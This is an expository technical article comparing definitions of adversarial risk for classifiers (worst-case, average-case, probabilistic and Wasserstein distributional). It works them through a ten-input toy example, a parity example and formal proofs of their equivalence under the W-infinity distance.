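# Definitions of adversarial risk: worst-case, distributional, probabilistic and average-case robustness

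## The competing definitions and an example on which they disagree

Adversarial risk measures how badly a machine-learning model performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers use it mostly for classifiers, programs that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier can label nearly all of its test photographs correctly but mislabel copies with changes too small for a person to notice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, credit much of the interest in these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who produced pairs of images that looked identical to the human eye but received different labels.

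A robust classifier withstands such changes, but researchers have defined "withstands" in several exact ways that conflict. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, observe that adversarial risk has no universally accepted definition, even for two classes and a single measure of distance. Some of the differences are technical. Others concern what the attacker can do, or whether there is an attacker at all, and these are large enough that the same classifier can have a failure rate of 4% under one definition and 66% under another.

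### Ordinary risk

Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when $h(x)$ differs from $y$ and 0 otherwise. Training usually relies on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Inputs and labels arrive together from a data distribution $D$. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so a test set stands in for it. The ordinary risk of $h$ is its expected loss,

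$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws from $D$. Under the 0-1 loss this is just the error rate, and one minus it is the clean accuracy.

The definitions are easy to compare on a toy example with ten equally likely inputs, all of one class. The inputs lie on a line at distances 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 2.0 above a threshold at zero. The classifier gives the correct label to anything above zero and the wrong label to anything at or below it. It labels all ten inputs correctly before any perturbation, so the ordinary risk is 0%.

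### Perturbations and threat models

A perturbation $\delta$ changes an input $x$ into $x+\delta$. How much damage perturbations can do depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers by their goals, knowledge and starting inputs. An attacker may want one specific wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). The attacker may know the model's internals and training data, or may only be able to send it inputs and see the labels it returns. The attacker may have to start from an input that someone else supplied, or may be free to build one from scratch.

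Most researchers who study defenses answer these questions the same way. They assume the attacker receives a random input from the data distribution and may add any perturbation $\delta$ whose size $\|\delta\|$ is at most $\epsilon$, the pointwise budget. For images, the size is often either the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Neither measure matches human perception very well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person would barely notice an image shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift usually counts as a large perturbation under any such measure. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and had found no compelling case at the time of writing. The budget $\epsilon$ is best thought of as a convenient assumption about the attacker, and any percentage computed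 from it depends on that assumption.

### The worst perturbation of an average input

A classifier is pointwise robust at an input $x$ if no perturbation within the budget causes an error there:

$$h(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

That is a property of one input. To get a single number for the whole classifier, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker perturb each input before the classifier sees it, and then average:

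$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Under the 0-1 loss, adversarial risk is the share of inputs at which the classifier is not pointwise robust, including those it misclassifies without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is one minus adversarial risk.

In the toy case, take $\epsilon = 0.5$. The attacker can push the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4 down to the threshold. The other eight inputs are at 0.6 or higher, so they are out of reach. Two of the ten inputs fail, so the adversarial risk is 20%.

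Adversarial risk takes the worst case over perturbations and then averages over inputs drawn from the data distribution. The attacker can therefore choose any allowed $\delta$ but cannot choose $x$. Gilmer and colleagues describe the resulting quantity as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee." Mądry and colleagues describe a guarantee that if the adversarial loss is small, no allowed attack will fool the network. This holds when the risk is zero or very nearly zero. But their own best network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. At least 54% of the test images were therefore open to attack, and an attacker who could choose the image could have picked any of them.

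Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so researchers run an attack, which is a search for a damaging perturbation, and count how often it succeeds. The search can miss perturbations that exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) state the consequence formally in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, where they note that any particular attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, and hence an upper bound on robust accuracy. These bounds can be far from the true values. PixelDefend, a defense for CIFAR-10 classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 75% under its original evaluation and below 10% under the paper's stronger attack.

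Another ambiguity would remain even if the maximum were easy to compute. Which label *should* the altered input $x'$ have? Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by what the prediction $h(x')$ must differ from in order to count as an error:

- the true label of the original input $x$ (the corrupted-instance definition)
- the classifier's own prediction on $x$ (the prediction-change definition)
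- the true label of $x'$ itself (the error-region definition)

All of them agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and the perturbation is too small to change the true class. This is a reasonable assumption for photographs with faint noise, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose the true class in the toy case changes at zero. An input that the attacker moves from 0.2 to −0.3 then belongs to the other class, and the classifier labels it correctly. The error-region risk is 0%, while the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are both still 20%.

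Diochnos and colleagues favor the error-region definition in general, because only that definition ensures that a successful attack causes a real misclassification. The formula of Mądry and colleagues uses the corrupted-instance definition. Pydi and Jog note that under this definition, even the best possible classifier can have a positive adversarial risk. In their two-class setting, the risk can be zero only if the classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. The toy figures use the corrupted-instance definition, assuming that a perturbation of 0.5 doesn't change the true class.

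### Random perturbations

Nobody has to be choosing the perturbation. Cameras shake and microphones pick up traffic. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, set the worst-case formula beside one in which the perturbation comes from a fixed probability distribution $P$:

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big].$$

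Here the formula averages over inputs and perturbations alike and maximizes nothing. Under the 0-1 loss, one minus this quantity is average-case robustness.

Let the noise in the toy case be uniform on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which has length 1. The input at 0.2 reaches the threshold when the noise falls between −0.5 and −0.2, a stretch of length 0.3, so it fails 30% of the time. The input at 0.4 fails when the noise falls between −0.5 and −0.4, which happens 10% of the time. The other eight inputs never fail. The average failure rate over all ten inputs is (0.3 + 0.1)/10, or 4%. This is a fifth of the adversarial risk, although the noise has the same size limit as the attacker's perturbations.

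That 4% depends on the choice of noise. If the noise is uniform on the interval from −0.5 to 0, so that it always points toward the threshold, the error doubles to 8%. If the noise is always −0.5, the error is 20%, the same as the adversarial risk. An *average-case* figure therefore means little unless the distribution is stated. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the difference in terms of two adversaries. The worst-case adversary searches the whole set of perturbations for the most damaging one. A "lazy" adversary picks only the set and a probability distribution over it, and the perturbation is then drawn at random. In practice the right distribution may be unknown, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses how to estimate risk in that case.

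Worst-case robustness also has a weakness, because it needs a hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Rice and colleagues give the example of Gaussian noise, which can move an input arbitrarily far, so a maximum over every possible perturbation is meaningless. In the toy case, all ten inputs would fail, nearly always because of a perturbation so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

Probabilistic robustness is an attempt at a middle way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for a single input as the probability that the classifier still gives the correct label after a random perturbation. For the toy inputs it is 0.7 at distance 0.2, 0.9 at distance 0.4, and 1 everywhere else. The mean of those ten numbers is 0.96, which is average-case robustness again. What turns it into a different criterion is a pass mark. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically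 Robust Learning*, fix a tolerance $\rho$, the share of random perturbations that may cause an error before an input counts as not robust, and measure the share of inputs that exceed it:

$$R_{\rho}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\,\Pr_{\delta\sim P}[h(x+\delta)\neq y] > \rho\,\big\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 0.2$ and the original uniform noise, the input at 0.2 fails because 30% is more than 20%, and the input at 0.4 passes because 10% is less. One input in ten fails, so the risk is 10%.

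For losses other than 0-1, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum in adversarial risk with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations. This amounts to discarding the most damaging share $\rho$ and taking the maximum over the rest. They then average over inputs as before. They use this definition because a few rare perturbations may cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training.

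The probabilistic figure does not always lie between the average-case and worst-case figures. In the toy case, it is 20% when the tolerance $\rho$ is below 0.1, equal to the adversarial risk. It is 10% for tolerances between 0.1 and 0.3, including the $\rho = 0.2$ used above. At a tolerance of 0.3, every input passes and the probabilistic figure falls to 0%, although the noise still causes errors 4% of the time, which is the average-case figure.

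### Moving the whole distribution

So far the limit has applied to each input separately, but a distributional attacker is limited in how far it moves the distribution of inputs as a whole. This shift is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of mass needed to turn one distribution into the other. $W_1$ measures movement by the average distance that the mass travels. $W_2$ uses the square root of the average squared distance, which gives long moves more weight. $W_\infty$ uses the longest distance that any of the mass travels.

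Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train classifiers with this kind of change in mind. The aim of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (Wasserstein DRO) is to make the following risk small:

$$R_{W}(h) = \sup_{Q\,:\,W_p(Q,D)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

Here $Q$ is any distribution within distance $r$ of the data, and $\sup$ is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no distribution attains it. Sinha and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing a label, so the attacker can alter a photograph of a cat but can't relabel it as a dog.

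Adversarial risk takes the maximum loss for each input and then averages over inputs, whereas Wasserstein DRO risk averages the loss under each distribution the attacker could produce and then takes the maximum over those distributions. The order matters because an attacker whose budget limits only the average perturbation can use it where it does the most harm. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that this attacker can move inputs near the decision boundary only slightly and use the rest of the budget on inputs farther away. They note that, for any finite $p$, this attacker is strictly stronger than a pointwise attacker with the same numerical budget.

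In the toy case, moving the nearest input to the threshold uses 0.2 of the 0.5 allowed, and the distributional attacker can use the remainder on other inputs. With radius 0.5, an attacker who moves inputs to the threshold, nearest first, causes errors on about 52% of the probability mass under $W_2$ and about 66% under $W_1$. Some of that mass moves more than twice as far as the pointwise attacker could have moved it.

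### Choosing the starting input

The remaining possibility is that the attacker picks $x$ as well as $\delta$. Uesato and colleagues begin from the observation that a model with a low expected risk can perform arbitrarily badly on any particular input. Where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, they suggest, one might want a small worst-case risk, meaning the largest loss on any input that the data distribution can produce. They treat adversarial risk as a more tractable stand-in for it. When the attacker may also perturb the input of their choice, the quantity becomes

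$$R_{\max}(h) = \sup_{(x,y)\in\mathrm{supp}(D)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y),$$

where $\mathrm{supp}(D)$ is the set of inputs and labels that $D$ can produce. Nothing is left to average. In the toy case the attacker takes the input at 0.2, pushes it to the threshold, and succeeds every time. The same would be true if only one input in a million were vulnerable, provided the attacker could find it.

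| Definition | Average over | Maximum over | Failure in the toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | inputs | nothing | 0% |
| Average-case, uniform noise on [−0.5, 0.5] | inputs and perturbations | nothing | 4% |
| Probabilistic, same noise, $\rho = 0.2$ | inputs | perturbations, minus the worst 20% | 10% |
| Adversarial risk, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | inputs | perturbations | 20% |
| Wasserstein DRO, $W_2$, $r = 0.5$ | inputs from the shifted distribution | distributions | about 52% |
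| Wasserstein DRO, $W_1$, $r = 0.5$ | inputs from the shifted distribution | distributions | about 66% |
| Free choice of starting input, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | nothing | inputs and perturbations | 100% |

A classifier can improve under one of these definitions and get worse under another. Suppose the toy classifier is retrained, so that three of the ten inputs now sit at a distance of 0.45 and the other seven at 2.0. The adversarial risk rises from 20% to 30%. But each of the three nearby inputs now fails on only 5% of draws, so the error under uniform noise falls from 4% to 1.5%, and no input counts as failing at $\rho = 0.2$. The new classifier is therefore better against sensor noise but worse against an attacker who perturbs every input.

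### Three attackers

Which of these numbers matters depends on who the attacker is. In several of the oldest security problems, the attacker usually chooses the input. Gilmer and colleagues mention the spammer who builds an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, and the malware author who can write any program that does the intended damage. Neither starts from a randomly drawn input and makes a small change to it. Some attackers, however, must start from a particular input. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to show that match, but can crop and visibly distort it because the viewers also want the stream to get through.

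An attacker who shifts the distribution changes the inputs as a whole, and may change some much more than others. The same mathematics applies when no one is attacking, and Sinha and colleagues consider changes in the population of inputs and changes of domain as well as deliberate attacks. Training against this attacker differs in practice from training against a pointwise one. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks that others had already trained, which improved Wasserstein robustness but left pointwise robustness unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who moves second can collect samples from it and train on them. The distribution is no longer fixed if the attacker responds to each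 new model.

Finally, an attacker may be absent most of the time. All of the risks above except the ordinary one assume that something disturbs the inputs, whether deliberately or by chance. Defending against the disturbance can make the classifier worse on undisturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models and found that adversarial training, or training on the worst perturbations an attack can find, improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness but reduced accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a stop-sign detector that resists imperceptible tampering but misreads more untouched signs. Whether it is a better detector depends in part on the attack prevalence $\pi$, the share of inputs that come from an attacker.

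## When shifting the distribution equals perturbing each input

In the ten-input example, the Wasserstein risks of 52% and 66% were far above the adversarial risk of 20% because both used distances that limit only an average of the moves. $W_\infty$ limits the longest move, so a distributional attacker with radius 0.5 can move only the two nearest inputs as far as the threshold, and the risk is again 20%.

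This agreement is general. Under mild conditions on the loss, every classifier $h$ and every data distribution $D$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big] \;=\; \sup_{Q\,:\,W_\infty(Q,D)\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The left side is the adversarial risk $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)$ with pointwise budget $\epsilon$, and the right side is the Wasserstein DRO risk with $p=\infty$ and radius $\epsilon$. The equality requires each input to keep its label when it is perturbed. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) ensure this in *Better Safe Than Sorry* by giving label changes infinite transport cost, as Sinha and colleagues do. Pydi and Jog instead shift the inputs of each class separately and hold the share of each class fixed.

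### The proof

The proof uses couplings. A coupling of $D$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution over pairs in which the first member follows $D$ and the second follows $Q$. The distance $W_\infty(Q,D)$ is at most $\epsilon$ exactly when, under some coupling, the two members of a pair are within $\epsilon$ of each other with probability 1.

The first half of the proof shows that the distributional attacker can do at least as much damage as the pointwise one. For each input $x$ with label $y$, choose a point $m(x,y)$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ at which the loss is as large as possible. If no point attains the supremum, choose one whose loss is within some small $\eta$ of it. Now let $Q$ be the distribution of the altered inputs with their original labels. Pairing each $x$ with its own $m(x,y)$ gives a coupling of $D$ and $Q$ in which nothing moves farther than $\epsilon$, so $W_\infty(Q,D)\le\epsilon$.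 The expected loss under $Q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(m(x,y)),y)\big] \;\ge\; R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)-\eta.$$

The distributional attacker can choose $Q$, so the highest risk it can achieve is at least the risk under $Q$. Since $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small, the right side of the theorem is at least the left.

For the other half, take any $Q$ with $W_\infty(Q,D)\le\epsilon$, and let $\gamma$ be a coupling that moves nothing farther than $\epsilon$. It pairs each original input $x$ with an altered input $x'$ that has the same label. Then

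$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x'),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\ell(h(x'),y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big] = R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h).$$

The inequality holds because the pointwise attacker could have moved $x$ to $x'$, so the loss at $x'$ is at most the worst loss that attacker could cause. This is true for every allowed $Q$, and therefore for the supremum over them.

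$W_\infty$ is an infimum over couplings, so the longest move could in principle approach $\epsilon$ without any single coupling attaining it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, rule this out by taking a sequence of couplings whose longest moves are below $\epsilon+1/n$ and showing that some subsequence converges to a coupling whose longest move is at most $\epsilon$.

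The budget rule matters only in the middle inequality of the second half. If $\gamma$ only had to keep the *average* move below $\epsilon$, some $x'$ could lie outside the pointwise attacker's reach, and the inequality could fail.

### Conditions on the loss

The loss doesn't have to be convex, smooth or even continuous. For inputs that are vectors of real numbers, Pydi and Jog require only that it be Lebesgue measurable in the input, a technical condition that ordinary losses satisfy. In more general spaces, they use a somewhat stronger condition, upper semi-analyticity, so that the worst-case loss has a well-defined expectation.

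A further condition, upper semi-continuity, guarantees that a worst perturbation exists. It allows the loss to jump up at a point but not down. The cross-entropy loss of a network built from continuous operations satisfies it. The 0-1 loss may not, but a worst perturbation still exists, because a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 always attains its supremum at some allowed point.

### Four ways to describe the same attacker

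The literature contains several formulations of adversarial risk that look different on paper. Pydi and Jog compare four of them, each with budget $\epsilon$:

- Set expansions: for two classes, enlarge the region that the classifier assigns to each class by $\epsilon$ on every side, and count the inputs of the other class that fall inside.
- Transport maps: the attacker fixes a rule that sends each input of a given class to one nearby point.
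- Markov kernels: the attacker chooses a probability distribution over nearby points for each input, and draws the altered input from it.
- $W_\infty$ balls: the attacker chooses a shifted distribution for each class, within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

The set-expansion version is just the adversarial risk written geometrically. Let $A$ be the region labeled 1 and $A^c$ the rest, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the input distributions of the two classes, and let $w_0$ and $w_1$ be the shares of the classes. Write $A^{\oplus\epsilon}$ for all points within $\epsilon$ of some point in $A$. An attacker can make the classifier mislabel an input of class 0 precisely when the input lies in $A^{\oplus\epsilon}$, so

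$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h) = w_0\,p_0\big(A^{\oplus\epsilon}\big) + w_1\,p_1\big((A^c)^{\oplus\epsilon}\big).$$

The other three form a chain:

$$R_{\text{map}}(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{kernel}}(h)\;\le\;R_{W_\infty}(h).$$

The first inequality holds because a map is a kernel that puts all its probability on one point. The second holds because any kernel within budget shifts the distribution by at most $\epsilon$ in $W_\infty$ distance. Pydi and Jog prove that all three risks equal $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)$ when the loss is upper semi-continuous. For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the risks defined by maps and by $W_\infty$ balls both equal $R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h)$ for every Borel decision region, which includes any region met in practice.

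The attackers can do equal damage even when their options differ. Suppose every input sits at zero with the same label. A map has to send all of them to one place, while a kernel can send half to $-\epsilon$ and half to $\epsilon$. Randomizing the perturbation this way doesn't help against a fixed classifier that the attacker knows, because the loss at one of those two places is at least as high as the average over both, and a map can send every input there.

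Pydi and Jog had already pointed out a related difference in 2019. Their distributional attacker draws $x'$ from the shifted distribution given only the label $y$, without using the original $x$. A system that compared each $x$ with its replacement could therefore tell this attacker from a pointwise one. The expected loss is the same for both because it depends only on $x'$ and $y$.

### Why measurability matters

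Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and enlarging a measurable set can make it non-measurable. Pydi and Jog give an example in three dimensions. They start with a set in a plane that is Borel, the usual standard for measurability, but whose projection onto one axis is not. They then bend the set onto a half-cylinder of radius $\epsilon$ around that axis. The points of the axis within $\epsilon$ of the bent set are exactly those in the projection, so the enlarged set is not Borel either. If $A$ is a set like this, $p_0(A^{\oplus\epsilon})$ is undefined for a distribution defined only on Borel sets.

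The remedy is to extend the collection of sets that have probabilities. In Euclidean space, the enlargement of a Lebesgue measurable set is always Lebesgue measurable. Another fix replaces $A^{\oplus\epsilon}$ with its closed version, which contains every point whose distance to $A$ is at most $\epsilon$. This can add boundary points from which the attacker can't reach $A$. If $A = (0, 1]$, the point $-\epsilon$ is at distance $\epsilon$ from $A$, but a move of length $\epsilon$ takes it only to 0, which isn't in $A$. The two versions have the same probability when both classes have probability densities, since the extra boundary points then have probability zero.

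The proof above has the same problem when it chooses $m(x,y)$ for all inputs at once. An arbitrary collection of choices might not produce a distribution $Q$, so Pydi and Jog use a measurable selection theorem to find choices that do. They report that neglecting such issues may be harmless in applied work but has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

### The best possible classifier

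Shifted distributions also give a lower bound on adversarial risk. If an input of one class lies within $2\epsilon$ of an input of the other, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. Suppose class 0 has inputs at 0 and 3, class 1 has inputs at 0.8 and 6, all four are equally likely, and $\epsilon=0.5$. The attacker can move the inputs at 0 and 0.8 to 0.4, but can't merge any other pair from opposite classes. Every classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of at least 25%, even though a classifier could label all four inputs correctly without an attack.

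With more inputs, the attacker shifts the two classes so that they overlap as much as possible. The Bayes error of a pair of class distributions is the error rate of the best possible classifier for that pair. Pydi and Jog prove that the optimal adversarial risk is the largest Bayes error the attacker can create with such shifts. For equally common classes in Euclidean space,

$$\min_h R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h) \;=\; \frac12\Big[1-\inf_{p_0',\,p_1'} D_{TV}(p_0',p_1')\Big],$$

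where $p_0'$ and $p_1'$ range over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of $p_0$ and $p_1$. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the four-input case it falls to 1/2, which gives the 25% again. (In their abstract, Pydi and Jog call the optimal value the "minimum Bayes error", but their theorems minimize the total variation distance, which makes the Bayes error as large as possible.)

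In this game, the best classifier chosen before the attacker responds has the same risk as the best one chosen after seeing the shifted distributions. This result assumes that the defender knows both class distributions and can choose any decision region, and neither condition holds for a trained network. It also depends on the hard limit $\epsilon$. Pydi and Jog contrast it with earlier work that penalized perturbations instead of limiting them, and in which the game had no such equilibrium.

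Real image datasets can overlap in this sense. In 2019, Pydi and Jog calculated the optimal adversarial risk for CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets and found perturbation budgets at which it was above zero. At those budgets, no classifier could be perfectly accurate under attack, even on the training images.

### The same budget before training

Tao and colleagues apply the equivalence to an attacker who tampers with training data. This attacker slightly perturbs the training inputs and leaves their labels correct, in the hope that a model trained on them will do badly on clean inputs. Let $\hat D$ be the tampered distribution, within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the clean distribution $D$. Distance is symmetric, so $D$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $\hat D$. The clean distribution is therefore among the shifts that an attacker could make starting from $\hat D$, and

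$$R(h;D)\;\le\;\sup_{Q\,:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat D)\le\epsilon}R(h;Q)\;=\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(h;\hat D).$$

Adversarial training on the tampered data thus reduces an upper bound on the ordinary risk on clean data. However, the defender has to guess the attacker's budget. If the guess is too low, the bound may not hold, and if it is far too high, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

In one example, one feature indicates the label strongly and many others do so weakly, each with an average of size $\eta$. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $2\eta$ can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average. The best ordinary classifier for the tampered data relies on these reversed features, so it fails badly on clean data if there are enough of them. The best linear classifier under adversarial risk uses only the strong feature.

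### Which answer counts as wrong

In the theorem, the label $y$ stays with the input wherever the attacker moves it. That is the corrupted-instance rule for counting errors. Write $c(x)$ for the true label of $x$. The three definitions that Diochnos and colleagues distinguish can then be written as

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{corrupted}}(h) &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\,x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x:\ h(x')\ne c(x)\big],\\
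R_{\text{change}}(h) &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\,x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x:\ h(x')\ne h(x)\big],\\
R_{\text{region}}(h) &= \Pr_x\big[\exists\,x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x:\ h(x')\ne c(x')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the first of these constant-in-the-ball risk and the last exact-in-the-ball risk. To have zero constant-in-the-ball risk, a classifier must give each input's correct label throughout the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it. To have zero exact-in-the-ball risk, it must match the true label at every point in the ball, even where that label differs from the input's.

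Their example of parity makes the conflict as sharp as it can be. Let the inputs be strings of three bits, all equally likely, and let the true label be "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones. The attacker may flip one bit, which always changes the true label. Compare a classifier that computes parity perfectly with one that answers "even" to everything:

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change | Error-region |
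|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect parity | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "even" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer whenever the attacker flips a bit, but under two of the definitions every such change is a failure. Minimizing corrupted-instance risk here therefore favors the useless classifier. Gourdeau and colleagues note that on a bounded input space, when the budget is large enough, only a constant classifier can have zero corrupted-instance risk.

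The corrupted-instance risk can also be lower than the error-region risk. Suppose all inputs sit at 1, the true class changes at 0.7, and the classifier changes its answer only at 0. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move an input to 0.6, where the true class has changed but the classifier's answer has not. The corrupted-instance risk is zero and the error-region risk is 100%. A classifier can therefore have a low corrupted-instance risk even if it often fails to change its answer when the true class changes.

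Diochnos and colleagues show how much the choice of definition can matter with monotone conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the learned list has the same 5 plus 45 redundant ones. On a random string, about half of the 50 bits are 0, so changing the classifier's answer takes about 25 flips on average. Making the classifier wrong usually takes only the 2 or 3 flips that set the true bits to 1. The correct answer is then "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" because some of the redundant bits are 0. This classifier is therefore about ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition. They also found that FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overlong lists of this kind for many true rules.

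A serious drawback of the error-region definition is that it requires the true label of the altered input, whereas the corrupted-instance definition requires only the label of the original. Gourdeau and colleagues show that it may be impossible to learn the altered input's label from data alone. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every naturally occurring input, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. These two rules agree on all such inputs, so no amount of data can show which is correct. But an attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any classifier is wrong there under one of them. Its error-region risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100%, and one of them must be at least 50%.

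They extend this argument to almost every class of rules. Unless the class is trivial, with at most two rules that disagree on every input, no algorithm can learn it from a reasonable number of examples for every data distribution, even against an attacker who can flip only one bit. Assumptions about the distribution help to some extent. For example, monotone conjunctions over $n$ uniformly random bits are learnable if the attacker flips at most on the order of $\log n$ of them, but not if the number of flips grows faster.

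Gourdeau and colleagues nonetheless prefer the error-region definition, as do Diochnos and colleagues. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts it for problems in which much of the probability lies near the true boundary, where small changes often alter the right answer.

The definition of an error is a separate choice from whether to perturb points or distributions. The $W_\infty$ proof also works for error-region risk, if the loss is 1 wherever $h(x')\ne c(x')$ and 0 elsewhere. The risk then equals the worst ordinary error over all input distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$, with each moved input given the true label at its new position, $c(x')$, rather than its original label.

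What a "distributional" attacker can do therefore depends on its budget rule. If the rule limits the longest move, a proof that bounds the adversarial risk also bounds the $W_\infty$ risk at the same radius, so reporting both numbers adds no evidence of robustness. The distributional attacker differs from the per-input attacker only when the budget rule changes, as it does for Wasserstein balls with finite $p$, where a short move at one input allows a longer move at another.

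## Attackers with an average budget: Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization

With a finite $p$, the attacker has one budget for all the inputs together, and in the ten-input example the pointwise attack would leave most of it unused. That attack moves the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4 to the threshold, which is an average movement of 0.06 over all ten inputs. A $W_1$ attacker with radius 0.5 can move the inputs more than eight times as far in total.

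Khim and Loh (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that the distributional attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise attacker. If no input moves farther than $r$, the average distance moved is at most $r$, and so is the root mean square distance. The $W_p$ ball therefore contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius, so the worst case over the $W_p$ ball is at least as bad.

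The comparison is a little unfair, since it uses the same number for two different quantities. A $W_1$ attacker with radius 0.06 causes the same 20% error as the pointwise attacker with budget 0.5, so the 66% error at $W_1$ radius 0.5 mostly reflects a much larger budget. The choice of $p$ also matters, because a higher $p$ penalizes long moves more heavily. At radius 0.5, the worst-case error falls from 66% for $p=1$ to 52% for $p=2$, about 30% for $p=10$ and about 23% for $p=20$, approaching the pointwise figure of 20%.

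### Spending the budget

For the 0-1 loss, finding the best attack is a packing problem. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) shows that the attacker should start with the inputs closest to an error and move each just far enough to cause one, until the budget runs out. If the remaining budget doesn't cover all of the last input's probability, the attacker can move part of it.

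Each toy input has probability 0.1, so moving it a distance $d$ uses $0.1\,d$ of a $W_1$ budget and $0.1\,d^2$ of a $W_2$ budget. The budgets are $0.5$ for $W_1$ and $0.5^2=0.25$ for $W_2$.

| Inputs moved to the threshold | Total $W_1$ cost | Total $W_2$ cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
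| 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.364 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.560 |

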